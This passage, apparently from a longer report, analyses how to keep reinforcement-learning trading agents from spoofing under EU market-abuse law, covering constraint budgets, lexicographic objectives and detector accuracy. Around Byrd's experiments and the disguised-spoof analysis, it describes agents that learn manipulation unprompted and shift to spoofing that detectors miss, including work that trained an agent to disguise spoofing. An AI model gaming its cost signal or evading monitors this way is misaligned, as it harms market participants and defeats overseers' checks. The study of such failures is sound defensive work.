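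All of this requires a model of what each action can lead to. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers strict guarantees during and after training, provided the designer knows the dynamics that matter for safety. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns those dynamics from data, so its guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty. In *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the system learns the mask itself. Violations were most common early, when the mask was still inaccurate, and then fell to nearly zero.

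For a trading agent, the relevant dynamics include how other traders will react to an order, and nobody has a complete model of those reactions. The firm can avoid needing one by writing a mask that depends only on the agent's own actions. For instance, it could stop the agent from having a small bid and a much larger offer open at the same time, or build an agent without the actions that spoofing requires. The first rule would prevent the spoof in the order-book example, but it would also block some honest strategies, since a firm that quotes on both sides of the book may well have more to sell than to buy. It also would not stop forms of manipulation that its designers had not thought of. A mask can guarantee that the agent never takes the actions on a list, but that does not guarantee compliance with Article 15 of MAR, which bans manipulation without listing specific actions.

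### Learning without violations along the way

One of the algorithms in the first Castellano paper learns by trial and error and removes an option the first time it causes damage. An option that causes damage with probability $\mu$ is tried $1/\mu$ times on average before it is removed. The researchers prove that the algorithm finds every unsafe option in a finite expected time, but they call unsafe events during training "unavoidable" because it starts with no model of its environment. If the firm lets its agent keep learning in the live market, each of these events may be an offence.

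Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, show how to do better when a safe policy is known at the start. Their algorithm follows that policy until it has enough data. It then considers only policies that stay within the budget even on a pessimistic estimate, and picks the one with the highest optimistic estimate of reward. With high probability, it never uses a policy that exceeds the budget. If a safe policy is known to exist but has not been identified, a second algorithm keeps the accumulated excess below a fixed bound, however long training lasts.

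In this literature, "zero constraint violation" means that the policy's expected cost is within the budget in every episode, and Liu and colleagues require the budget to be positive. An agent with a budget of 0.05 that spoofed on 5% of days throughout its training would have zero constraint violation by this definition.

The starting policy must also be strictly safe, meaning that its expected cost is below the budget. No policy has an expected cost below zero, so the guarantee cannot apply when the budget is zero. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee to agents with several objectives but still requires a known strictly safe policy. If none is known, the algorithm accumulates a constant amount of violation while it searches for one.

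Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, calculate what a thin safety margin costs. They measure regret, the performance that the agent loses while learning compared with the best safe policy. For any algorithm that stays within its budget in every episode, there are problems on which regret over $T$ episodes is at least of the order

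$$\frac{\sqrt{T}}{\rho} + \frac{1}{m\rho},$$

where $m$ is the margin by which the starting policy is below the budget and $\rho$ is the largest margin that any policy achieves. A trading agent's safest policy is not to trade, which costs nothing, so if it starts there, both margins equal the budget itself. Ignoring constants, the second term is 400 for a budget of 0.05 and 1,000,000 for a budget of 0.001, and it grows without limit as the budget approaches zero.

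The amount of data needed grows in the same way. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) proves that finding a good policy that stays within the budget takes a number of samples proportional to $1/\rho^2$ in the hardest cases. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) finds the same dependence for agents that learn by interacting with their environment. Cutting the trading agent's budget from 0.05 to 0.001 would thus require 2,500 times as much data. If the firm tolerated a small excess over the budget, the agent would need about as much data as one with no constraint.

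None of this proves that an agent cannot learn at a budget of exactly zero. The bounds describe worst cases for algorithms that must estimate an average cost precisely enough to stay just below a limit. At zero, the learner only needs to find out which outcomes are possible. Castellano and colleagues show that

$$N \ge \frac{1}{\mu}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{S}|^2|\mathcal{A}|}{\delta}$$

samples of each action in each state are enough to do this with confidence $1-\delta$, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions and $\mu$ is now the smallest probability of any outcome that can occur. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, $\mu = 0.001$ and 95% confidence, this comes to about 19,800 samples of each, or 198 million in total. A fast simulator could supply them, though a real order book has vastly more than 1,000 states. The result also comes with a $\delta$, here the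 chance that the learner has missed a possible outcome and wrongly believes an action to be safe.

### Not trading as the only certain compliance

Suppose the detector wrongly flags the example agent once on 0.1% of the days when it trades honestly. As with the accidental violations in the earlier example, the agent can avoid these flags only by staying out of the market, so only a policy of never trading satisfies a zero budget. The table compares a zero budget with two looser constraints, assuming that the agent can postpone any spoof until it has finished its honest trading for the day.

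| Constraint | Most profitable policy | Spoofs per year | Profit per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathbb{E}[C] \le 0$ | Never trade | 0 | 0 |
| $\mathbb{E}[C] \le 0.001$ | Trade honestly every day | 0 | 10 |
| $\mathbb{P}(C \le 1) = 1$ | Trade honestly, then spoof once if there has been no flag | About 250 | 29.98 |

With whole-number costs, an almost-sure limit has no setting between the first row and the last. McMahan and Zhu prove that a slight change in the budget or the costs can make the best achievable reward jump. In this example, raising the chance of a flag from zero to one in a billion would cut the permitted profit from 10 a day to zero.

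An agent trained on little data might not discover this. Honest trading is first flagged after 1,000 trading days on average, and until then it looks perfectly safe. An algorithm that rules out any action after its first flag would eventually rule out honest trading too, so longer training would make the agent comply better with its constraint but leave it useless.

The Lagrangian method leads to the same result more slowly. With a budget of zero, each flag raises the multiplier $\lambda$, and the usual update can never lower it because the recorded cost is never below the budget. The penalty outweighs the gain from spoofing once $\lambda$ passes 20, but it outweighs the gain from honest trading only when $0.001\lambda$ exceeds 10, which happens at $\lambda = 10{,}000$. If each flag adds 1 to the multiplier, honest trading would last for about ten million simulated days. A firm that stopped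 training while $\lambda$ was between 20 and 10,000 would probably have the agent it wanted, one that trades honestly and never spoofs, even though that agent failed to satisfy the constraint.

Theory offers little help in choosing when to stop. Proofs that such methods work usually assume the Slater condition, which is that a strictly safe policy exists. Yu, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, show that a suitable multiplier can exist without this condition, but they use the condition to bound the multiplier and to analyse their learning algorithm. In *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025), the bound on the multiplier is inversely proportional to the safety margin, so it is infinite when the margin is zero. In the trading example, a one-in-a-million chance of a flag would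 raise the multiplier needed to enforce the constraint from 10,000 to 10 million.

MAR, at least on its wording, covers an honest order that unexpectedly gives a misleading signal, so a trader who wants to be certain of never breaching it may have to stop trading. But the law does not require traders to stop, because it does not forbid taking a remote risk that an honest order will mislead. A zero budget on outcomes forbids even that risk, much as the Delaney clause did for food additives.

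Ganai and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about robots. They argue that in a random environment even the best policy often has some chance of a violation, which makes a strict requirement of zero violations "too conservative and impractical". Their method estimates how likely a violation is under the safest policy, then gives more weight in training to reward where that probability is low and to reducing violations where it is high. In simulated robot tasks, this produced few violations and sometimes none. However, a trading firm that used the method would again be weighing profit against the probability of an offence, which the zero budget was meant to end.

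A better remedy is to base the cost on the agent's actions rather than on what happens afterwards. If the detector applies a fixed test to the agent's own orders and cancellations, the agent can tell in advance whether an action will incur a cost, and it can trade all day without incurring any. The firm would then have a zero budget that its agent can learn to meet and can be shown to meet. How much this helped legally would depend on how well the test matched the definition of manipulation.

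Even this fails if the agent ever has no safe action. *The Weakest Link* (2026), which trains language models under worst-case limits, notes that no method can satisfy the constraint if the budget is below the smallest worst-case cost that any policy can achieve. A trading agent could face this if it took over another system's open orders when both cancelling them and leaving them open might mislead other traders. A zero budget then rules out every policy, and unlike an objective whose first priority is fewer violations, it gives the agent no reason to prefer one violation to ten.

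## Whether lexicographic objectives close the gap

A zero budget gives no guidance when every policy would exceed it. A lexicographic objective avoids this problem by ranking the two objectives instead of capping one of them. Training first looks for the policies with the lowest expected manipulation cost that any policy can achieve, and then picks the most profitable of them:

$$\Pi_1 = \arg\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[C], \qquad \pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_1}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[R].$$

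Lexicographic objectives are named after the way dictionaries order words. Profit matters only between policies with the same expected cost, just as the second letter matters only between words with the same first letter. For the example agent, $\Pi_1$ contains every policy that never spoofs. The best of these trades honestly and earns 10 a day.

### The case for a strict ranking

The main attraction of a lexicographic objective is that no amount of profit can outweigh a violation. Under the ranking, the example agent never spoofs, even if one spoof would earn a million. A fixed penalty stops deterring spoofing once a spoof earns more than the penalty, and a positive budget always permits some violations. The firm also doesn't have to choose a budget or penalty weight, so nobody has to approve a number of offences.

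Weights also cause practical problems. *LPPG-RL* (2025), which presents a method for learning ranked objectives in continuous spaces, notes that developers who use a weighted sum have to set extreme weights by hand and search through the resulting trade-offs. Even then, nothing guarantees that the higher-ranked objective will hold.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) compares the approaches on a path-planning problem in which the shortest route to a target crosses an unsafe region. An agent with a penalty and an agent with a constraint threshold above zero both cut through part of the region to save distance. The lexicographic agent goes around it, as does an agent with a threshold of zero. Whenever some policy has an expected cost of zero, a lexicographic objective gives the same result as a zero budget, so the agent does not trade if honest orders carry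 any risk of a flag.

Shakerinava and colleagues also prove that, in finite problems with discounting, a strict ranking of objectives always has a best policy that makes a fixed choice in every state. But the best policy under a budget may have to randomize.

### How an agent learns a ranked objective

*Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári, 1998) is an early extension of reinforcement learning to ranked objectives. It describes a hungry donkey standing between two plates of food. If the donkey goes to one plate, somebody may steal the other, so a donkey that won't risk losing either stays put and starves. The paper solves this by ranking staying alive above guarding the plates.

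They note that a second objective is useful only if several policies tie on the first. They therefore cap the value of food at the amount the donkey needs to survive, so that all policies that keep it alive tie. The cap made the values harder to calculate, so they used an approximation that can miss the best policy. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticizes later methods that use such thresholds as heuristics without guarantees. The Bellman equation, which derives the value of a state from the values of its possible next states, does not apply to these methods.

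No trading policy can commit fewer than zero violations of a ban. In theory, then, many policies tie for the best possible compliance without anyone having to set an acceptable level of manipulation.

Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, added slack because they thought a strict order "too rigid" for cases where a tiny risk would bring a large saving. Their algorithm, lexicographic value iteration, takes the objectives one at a time. For the trading agent, it would start with cost and ignore profit. For each state $s$ and action $a$, it computes $Q_C(s,a)$, the expected future cost if the agent takes that action and then keeps cost as low as possible. The values can all start at zero. The algorithm then repeatedly replaces each one with the immediate cost plus the discounted value of the lowest-cost action in the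 next state, until they almost stop changing.

Next, the algorithm discards every action whose expected cost is more than a tolerance $\eta$ above the lowest:

$$A_2(s) = \Big\{a : Q_C(s,a) - \min_{a'} Q_C(s,a') \le \eta\Big\}.$$

Finally, it does the same calculation for profit, choosing only among the actions left in $A_2(s)$. Setting $\eta$ to zero gives the strict ranking.

In the order-book example, suppose the agent has placed its 20,000 false offers and bought its 1,000 shares. Cancelling the offers would add 1 to its cost and leaving them open would add nothing, so the algorithm rules out cancelling before comparing profits. The agent can still place large offers, but it must leave them open and sell if buyers accept, so there is no point in placing them as a bluff.

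Wray and colleagues tested the algorithm on route planning for a car that can drive itself only on main roads, using real street maps from ten American cities. The planner put travel time first while the driver was alert and fatigue first once the driver was tired. It could lengthen the expected travel time by up to 10 seconds to use roads where the car could drive itself. On streets near Boston Common, it chose a direct route for an alert driver and a longer, self-driven one for a tired driver. The largest problem, in New York, had 3,608 states and took about 12% longer to solve than it did with a weighted sum of the same objectives.

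That algorithm needs a model of how the environment responds. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) developed methods that learn from experience, and proved that the methods converge to lexicographically optimal policies. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that the proofs rest on assumptions and do not guarantee safety during learning. A trading agent using these methods to learn in a live market could therefore commit violations before learning to avoid them.

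Later work has tried to enforce the order during training. *LPPG-RL* restricts each policy update to directions that respect the higher-ranked objectives. *LexiSafe* (2026) learns offline from recorded data, so the agent does not have to commit new violations to learn. In one experiment the researchers ranked avoiding crashes first, controlling speed second and reward third, and then swapped the first two. In both cases, training reduced the first-ranked cost, then the second, and improved reward last.

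### Why a single reward cannot express the ranking

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes one number, but with a large enough penalty it can produce the same ranking for some problems. A penalty of 21 per spoof stops the example agent from spoofing, and Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

In general, though, no penalty is large enough to reproduce the strict ranking. If the penalty is 1,000 per violation, a one-in-a-million chance of a violation lowers the agent's expected score by 0.001, and any larger profit outweighs it. Under the strict ranking, no profit would justify that risk. Raising the penalty shrinks the risk the agent will accept for a given profit, but never to zero.

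No formula, however complicated, can reproduce this ranking by giving each policy a single real number. Suppose a formula $U$ did, with higher numbers for higher-ranked policies. For each average $x$ between 0 and 10, take two policies that both spoof $x$ times a day on average, one of which also trades honestly and so earns more. $U$ must be higher for the more profitable policy, and the gap between the two numbers must contain a fraction, as every gap between real numbers does. The ranking puts both policies with a smaller $x$ above both policies with a larger $x$, so the gaps for different values of $x$ never overlap, and each $x$ needs a different fraction. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 10 than there are fractions, so $U$ cannot exist.

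The strict ranking violates continuity, an assumption of expected utility theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1947 that the expected value of one number can represent preferences between gambles if those preferences meet four conditions, including continuity. Continuity requires that if $p$ is better than $q$ and $q$ is better than $r$, some mixture of $p$ and $r$ is exactly as good as $q$. Let $p$ be an honest day that earns 10, $q$ an honest day that earns 5, and $r$ a day with a spoof. Under the strict ranking, $p$ with any chance of $r$ is worse than $q$, while $p$ with no chance of $r$ is better, so no mixture is exactly as good as $q$.

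Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that even without continuity, preferences that meet the other three conditions can be represented by a list of numbers in order of priority. Shakerinava and colleagues extend this result to agents that make a series of decisions. They add an axiom called Safety First, under which any chance of a critically unsafe outcome is worse than every safe alternative. Two numbers are then enough: the probability of staying safe and the expected reward.

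A trading firm should be careful about copying that version, because nothing that happens after an unsafe event affects the value of the episode. As under a chance constraint, an agent that had already spoofed once would have no reason to avoid nine more spoofs. Ranking by the expected number of violations avoids this problem.

### When every policy breaks the law

The agent in the earlier example inherits another system's open orders. If whatever it does with them will mislead other traders at least once, its possible policies are as follows.

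| Policy | Violations | Profit for the day |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the orders at once | 1 | −40 |
| Leave them open until the close | 2 | 10 |
| Leave them open and spoof ten times | 12 | 210 |

A zero budget permits none of these. A penalty of 30 per violation gives scores of −70, −50 and −150, so the agent leaves the orders open. Under the lexicographic objective, the agent still has a best option, which is to cancel at once and take the loss. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022), in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, count this as an advantage over fixed constraints, which can be so tight that no policy satisfies them.

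A lexicographic objective that reduces twelve offences to one is an improvement, but Article 15 of MAR still forbids the remaining offence. The article contains no exception for a trader who chose the least manipulative option available, though a regulator could take that choice into account when setting the penalty.

When no policy meets the constraint, training with a zero budget fails visibly, but lexicographic training still returns a policy and correctly labels it optimal, so the firm could deploy it without noticing the violations. The firm therefore has to check the value of the first objective as well. If the lowest achievable cost is above zero, the firm needs some response other than deployment, such as passing the orders to a person who can contact the exchange.

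### Slack brings the budget back

The ranking requires the agent to know when two policies tie, but an agent that learns from experience has only estimates. Suppose an honest purchase and doing nothing both have a true future cost of zero, but a neural network estimates these costs at 0.0004 and 0.0003. An agent that followed the ranking strictly would do nothing, however profitable the purchase. Because estimates rarely tie exactly, profit would hardly ever affect the agent's choice, even when the estimates differ only by errors in the fourth decimal place.

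Practical methods therefore treat near-ties as ties. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) keeps every action within a small slack $\varepsilon$ of the best before moving to the next objective, and someone has to choose $\varepsilon$.

Miura and colleagues define slack over the whole run. If $C_{\min}$ is the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve and the slack is 0.05, the second stage of the trading problem becomes

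$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[C] \le C_{\min} + 0.05.$$

The example agent can avoid spoofing, so $C_{\min} = 0$ and the problem with a slack of 0.05 is exactly the CMDP with a budget of 0.05. The agent spoofs 12.5 times a year and earns 11 a day. With a slack of 0.001, it would still spoof once every four years on average. With the inherited orders, $C_{\min} = 1$, so a slack of 0.05 would give the agent a budget of 1.05.

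Miura and colleagues make the connection explicit by solving the problem as a series of constrained problems, each with a limit set by the one before. In their example, one route to a goal has a cost of 0 on the first objective and 1 on the second, and another route has these costs reversed. With slack of 0.3, the best policy takes the second route with probability 0.3. The slack acts as a budget, and the agent again randomizes and uses all of it.

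Wray and colleagues apply slack to each action instead, which has a different effect. Falling short by $\eta$ at every step adds up to

$$\eta + \gamma\eta + \gamma^2\eta + \dots = \frac{\eta}{1-\gamma},$$

so they set $\eta = (1-\gamma)\delta$, where $\delta$ here is the total slack. With $\delta = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.999$, each action may add at most 0.00005 to the expected cost. A deliberate spoof adds 1, so the algorithm discards it and the example agent never spoofs.

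Miura and colleagues consider this a defect, because the method leaves allowed slack unused and can produce policies arbitrarily worse than the best, but it is an improvement for a ban on manipulation. A tolerance on each action can allow small risks without allowing a violation that the agent chooses outright. The small risks still add up. An agent that places 1,000 orders a day, each with a 0.00005 chance of misleading someone, would also average 12.5 violations a year.

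The tolerance must also cover estimation errors. If each estimate can be wrong by 0.01 in either direction, the best action can look 0.02 worse than another, so the tolerance must be at least 0.02. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the guarantee on the discounted total then allows up to 20 violations. Setting the tolerance as a percentage of the best value would not help an agent whose best possible cost is zero, because the tolerance would also be zero and the agent would again choose between near-ties based on noise.

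Thresholds can also be reintroduced in evaluation. *LexiSafe* marks an agent as safe in its results if its cost is below 1. That may be a sensible standard for comparing algorithms, but a firm that used it to approve a trading agent would still be setting a violation budget.

### Side constraints and goals

Even without slack, a lexicographic objective differs from a prohibition. The philosopher Robert Nozick described the difference in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A person can treat respect for rights as a goal and try to minimize the total number of violations, or treat rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, even the goal of reducing violations. An article on Mises Wire compares side constraints to the rules of a game rather than moves within it.

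Pomona College's *Nozick on Rights* explains the distinction with a sheriff facing an angry mob that will kill several people unless he punishes an innocent man. Someone trying to minimize violations would punish the man, but a side constraint forbids it.

The first objective in lexicographic training is a goal in this sense. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) trains agents to follow norms by giving them −1 for each violation and ranking that score above everything else. It explains that maximizing the score means minimizing the expected number of violations. Such an agent will commit a violation if doing so prevents more than one later.

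Suppose a hedging program that the agent cannot switch off will send five misleading orders if the share price falls below $9.90 this afternoon, and the firm's cost signal counts each of those orders as a violation by the agent. The agent can prevent the fall by placing a large false bid now, which counts as one violation. If the price would otherwise fall with probability $p$, the expected number of violations from waiting is $5p$. The agent therefore places the false bid whenever $p$ is above 20%, even if doing so loses money.

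Article 15 forbids the false bid, and none of the exemptions in MAR lets a trader manipulate the market to prevent worse manipulation. In this respect the ban resembles a side constraint. The duties under Article 16 and MiFID II to prevent and detect manipulation are closer to a goal, since a firm meets them by making violations rarer. But they apply in addition to the ban, and a firm cannot satisfy them by breaching it.

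Shakerinava and colleagues compare lexicographic objectives to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a person or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Article 15 has no clause about inaction, so a trader does not engage in manipulation merely by failing to stop someone else's.

The resemblance to Nozick's theory is in form, because his reasons do not carry over easily. His constraints protect each person's capacity to plan and shape a life (Essential Scholars, 2022), whereas the ban on manipulation protects a market. Nozick's moral argument is also disputed. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) objects that he slides from claiming that rights constrain us "to some extent" to claiming that they do so "entirely". A legislature does not need to settle that dispute to enact a rule without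 exceptions for good results. It can do so on the practical ground that traders could easily claim their own manipulation had prevented something worse.

A firm can bring the training objective closer to a side constraint by adding a level to the ranking. At each step, the agent would first rule out any action that is itself a violation, unless every available action is one. Among the remaining actions, it would minimize expected later violations, and only then maximize profit. This agent would not place the false bid, even though more misleading orders might follow. The firm would still be answerable for the hedging program and should give someone, or the agent, a way to switch it off.

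The extra level also reduces the problem of slack. If the detector applies a fixed test to the agent's own orders and cancellations, the result is exactly 0 or 1, so actions can tie exactly at the top level and no slack is needed there. The level below still relies on estimates and needs some slack. That slack could no longer let the agent spoof when it had a lawful alternative, but it could let the agent accept, for profit, a small chance of reaching a state where every action is a violation.

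## Whether the cost signal measures manipulation

Budgets, chance constraints and lexicographic objectives all apply to the cost that the training system records. In most of the examples so far, that cost equalled the number of spoofs. A real detector misses some spoofs and flags some legitimate orders, so a limit on the recorded cost sets a different limit on actual spoofing.

### From recorded violations to actual ones

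Suppose the firm divides the agent's day into $n$ short runs of orders and cancellations, called windows, and the detector judges each one separately. Let $M$ be the number of windows that contain manipulation. The detector's recall, $q$, is the share of those windows that it flags. Its false-positive rate, $f$, is the share of honest windows that it flags by mistake. If each flag adds 1 to the cost, the expected cost of a day is

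$$\mathbb{E}[C] = q\,\mathbb{E}[M] + f\,(n - \mathbb{E}[M]).$$

Setting this at or below the budget $d$ and solving for the manipulation gives, as long as $q$ is larger than $f$,

$$\mathbb{E}[M] \le \frac{d - fn}{q - f}.$$

With no false positives, the limit is $d/q$. A budget of 0.05 then allows the example agent 12.5 spoofs a year if the detector catches all of them, 25 if it catches half, and 125 if it catches one in ten. False positives lower the limit because they use up part of the budget. If $fn$ is larger than $d$, even an honest agent exceeds its budget and has to trade less.

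Missed detections also loosen a chance constraint. If a detector catches each spoof independently with probability 10%, it flags a day with ten spoofs with probability $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. Under $\mathbb{P}(C > 0) \le 0.05$, the example agent can therefore spoof ten times a day on 7.7% of days. This amounts to 192 spoofs a year, compared with 125 under a perfect detector.

A zero budget seems less sensitive to missed detections. Without false positives, the limit is $0/q$, which is zero for any positive recall $q$. Even if the detector catches only one spoof in a hundred, a spoofing agent's expected cost is above zero and so exceeds the budget. This holds only if every profitable kind of manipulation has some chance of being flagged.

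### Recall depends on what the agent learns to do

Recall depends partly on which kind of manipulation the agent chooses, and training influences that choice, but the formula treats recall as a fixed property of the detector. Suppose the example agent can spoof in two ways. A plain spoof earns 20, and the detector always catches it. A disguised spoof earns 15, perhaps because the agent splits the false order into smaller pieces, and the detector catches it less often. There are no false positives, and the agent can still make at most ten spoofs a day.

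| Recall for disguised spoofs | Spoofs per year with $d = 0.05$ | Spoofs per year with $d = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 0 |
| 10% | 125 | 0 |
| 1% | 1,250 | 0 |
| 0% | 2,500 | 2,500 |

As long as the budget is its only constraint, the agent favours the kind of spoof with the highest profit per unit of recorded cost. At 10% recall, a disguised spoof earns 150 per unit and a plain one earns 20, so the agent commits only disguised spoofs.

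The firm might not anticipate this. If 95% of the spoofs in its test data were plain and 5% were disguised, it would measure an overall recall of 95.5% and expect about 13 spoofs a year, but the agent would commit 125.

In the last row, the zero budget eliminates plain spoofs but not disguised ones. It can even favour manipulation over honest trading: if the detector occasionally flags honest trading and never flags disguised spoofing, a zero budget forbids the honest trading and permits the spoofing. A strict lexicographic ranking has the same effect.

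### An agent that learned to spoof

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) built a spoofing detector and used it to train trading agents in an open-source market simulator. The market had 500 agents that traded around random private valuations, 500 value traders that bought or sold when the price departed from their own estimate, and 10 fast traders that read the order book to predict short-term price moves. Byrd then added one experimental agent with a faster connection to the exchange than any of the fast traders.

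The first experimental agent was a hand-written spoofer that bought shares, used false bids to push up the price and then sold. It kept moving the bids so that they would not fill. Byrd ran 1,160 simulated days with different settings, including 200 without the manipulative steps. Spoofing was profitable at the expense of the order-book traders. The other two groups gained slightly, presumably because the order-book traders could no longer exploit them.

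These runs supplied the training data for the detector. Byrd cut each agent's activity into windows of 20 actions. Of the 2,611,707 windows, 84,666 (about 3.2%) came from the spoofer. The labels show which agent acted, but nobody judged whether a particular window would have broken the law.

A neural network could tell the windows apart based only on whether each action was an order or a cancellation and whether it was on the buy or sell side. Adding price and size did not improve accuracy, so the final detector uses neither. For each window, it outputs a number between 0 and 1, called its activation, which is high when the sequence resembles the spoofer's.

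Byrd next replaced the spoofer with an agent that learned by Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. The agent could buy at the market price, place a bid slightly below it, refresh or cancel that bid, sell its shares, or do nothing. Traders ordinarily do all of these things, and the agent's reward was profit minus a small transaction cost, but it still learned to spoof.

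Byrd then used the detector to discourage spoofing in two ways. Reward shaping multiplies the profit from closing a successful position by one minus the activation, so an activation of 0.9 leaves a tenth of the profit. Action reranking changes how the agent picks its next action. The detector first scores the sequence that each possible action $a$ would complete, and the agent then chooses with probability

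$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\,Q(s,a)\,[1 - \Theta_a]},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated value of the action and $\Theta_a$ is the activation it would produce. A high activation removes most of an action's appeal.

For comparison, Byrd tested an agent that could only buy at the market price, sell or do nothing, and two agents that followed fixed rules, one honest and one spoofing. The table gives average results per simulated day, in dollars.

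| Experimental agent | Mean activation | Its profit | Result for order-book traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed honest rules | 0.000 | 517 | −1,654 |
| Learning, without the actions needed to spoof | 0.000 | 405 | −1,776 |
| Fixed spoofing rules | 0.842 | 48,627 | −158,853 |
| Learning, unconstrained | 0.755 | 61,764 | −756,587 |
| Learning, action reranking | 0.043 | 21,871 | −83,964 |
| Learning, reward shaping | 0.072 | 19,987 | −86,130 |

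The unconstrained agent's profit of 61,764 comes from a version that bid for 2,500 shares, while its activation of 0.755 is an average over several order sizes. With bids for 1,500 shares, it earned 120,997. The two guided agents earned less than a fifth of that.

### How often the detector would flag an honest trader

Byrd held back 20% of the windows to test the detector, or about 505,400 honest windows and 16,900 from the spoofer. The final version flagged 36 honest windows, a false-positive rate of about 0.007%, and missed one of the spoofer's.

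An honest trader with 1,000 windows a day, or 20,000 orders and cancellations, would receive

$$1{,}000 \times \frac{36}{505{,}400} \approx 0.071$$

flags a day. That is one every 14 trading days, or about 18 a year.

Even this very accurate detector would therefore put an honest agent over a budget of 0.05. The agent would also fail the chance constraint $\mathbb{P}(C > 0) \le 0.05$, because about 6.9% of its days would contain at least one flag. To meet the budget, it would have to stay out of the market on about 30% of days.

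The firm could raise the budget to 0.071 to cover the false alarms, but 36 flags are too few to estimate their rate precisely. Under the usual statistical assumptions for rare events, the true rate could be from about 0.050 to 0.099 a day. If it were 0.050, the larger budget would also allow about five spoofs a year.

The single miss implies a recall above 99.99%, but only for the hand-written spoofer that produced both the training and test windows. If that recall held for other strategies, recorded and actual spoofing would be almost identical. The network's mean activation was 0.842 on the fixed spoofing rules, a separate program with a similar strategy. This is a reason to doubt that the recall would carry over to a strategy that an agent discovers for itself, although mean activation does not measure recall and some of that program's windows may have contained little spoofing.

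### What the order-book traders' losses may mean

Byrd concludes that the guided agents earned good profits without learning to spoof. That is less certain given that the order-book traders lost about 51 times as much in the reranked agent's market as under the fixed honest rules. The reranked agent had only 5% of the fixed spoofer's activation but made 45% of its profit, and the order-book traders lost 53% as much as in the fixed spoofer's market.

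One explanation is that the agent still misled other traders in ways the detector did not recognise. The other traders' gains and losses support this. Under the honest rules, value traders lost 30 on average and random-valuation traders gained 55. In the reranked agent's market, value traders gained 227 and random-valuation traders gained 1,263, which resembles a spoofed market on a smaller scale. The detector also treats a bid for 10 shares the same as a bid for 2,500, although the size of a false order is much of what makes it misleading.

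There is also an innocent explanation. The guided agents could place bids below the market price and wait, which neither of the two honest agents could do. A genuine bid for 2,500 shares shows as much demand in the order book as a false one, and fast traders who react to it may lose money without being deceived. Byrd had predicted that the guided agents would earn more than the restricted one because they had more actions available.

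The low activation is not enough to tell which explanation is right, because Byrd used the same detector to guide the agents and to score them. The score would have fallen whether the agent stopped spoofing or only changed how it spoofed. Byrd acknowledges this. He equates spoofing with high activation for the purposes of the paper and warns that the method can inhibit only what the detector recognises. A better test would use an agent that can place waiting bids but can never cancel them. If it still earned about 20,000 a day, the innocent explanation would be much more plausible.

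Agents can be trained to evade a detector. Byrd describes earlier work by Wang and Wellman (2020), who trained a spoofing agent to disguise its orders as market making, which means quoting prices to both buyers and sellers. They also trained a detector to identify spoofing despite the disguise.

### When spoofing pays for a learning algorithm

Training puts more pressure on a detector when spoofing is more profitable. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) examines when spoofing pays, using a deliberately simple model in which a trader buys and sells two contracts to reach a target level of growth. The trader moves across a small grid, where a blocked square represents a lack of willing counterparties and a manipulative trade can move the block. When honest and manipulative trades cost the same, spoofing was among the best actions in most positions. From one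 square, it reached the target in two steps instead of the four needed by honest trading.

The researchers removed spoofing from the best policy by raising the cost of a manipulative action from 1 to as much as 4.53. They also tried making manipulation unreliable, but spoofing remained among the best actions in several positions even when it moved the block only 10% of the time. They chose a grid on which manipulation could help and note that on other grids it might never be worthwhile.

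The fine worked in a model that applied it to every manipulative action. If a detector caught only one in ten of these actions, the extra 3.53 would have to be 35.3 to have the same average effect.

Martínez-Miranda and colleagues also modelled pinging, in which a fast trader places orders and cancels them almost immediately to find large orders not displayed in the order book. They treat pinging as controversial but not illegal. A detector that relies only on data about orders and cancellations might well misclassify it as spoofing.

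*Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, by Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, uses a more realistic model, in which a market maker delegates its decisions to a learning algorithm. The algorithm can place small or large orders at the best bid or ask, trade immediately, or do nothing. None of these actions is labelled spoofing. Spoofing appears as a sequence in which the algorithm places a large order on one side of the book before an order on the other side that the market maker wants filled. The results apply to any algorithm that finds the best fixed strategy based on its holdings and the state of the book.

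Their measure of the state of the book compares the volume at the best bid, $V^b$, with the volume at the best ask, $V^a$:

$$\omega = \frac{V^b - V^a}{V^b + V^a}.$$

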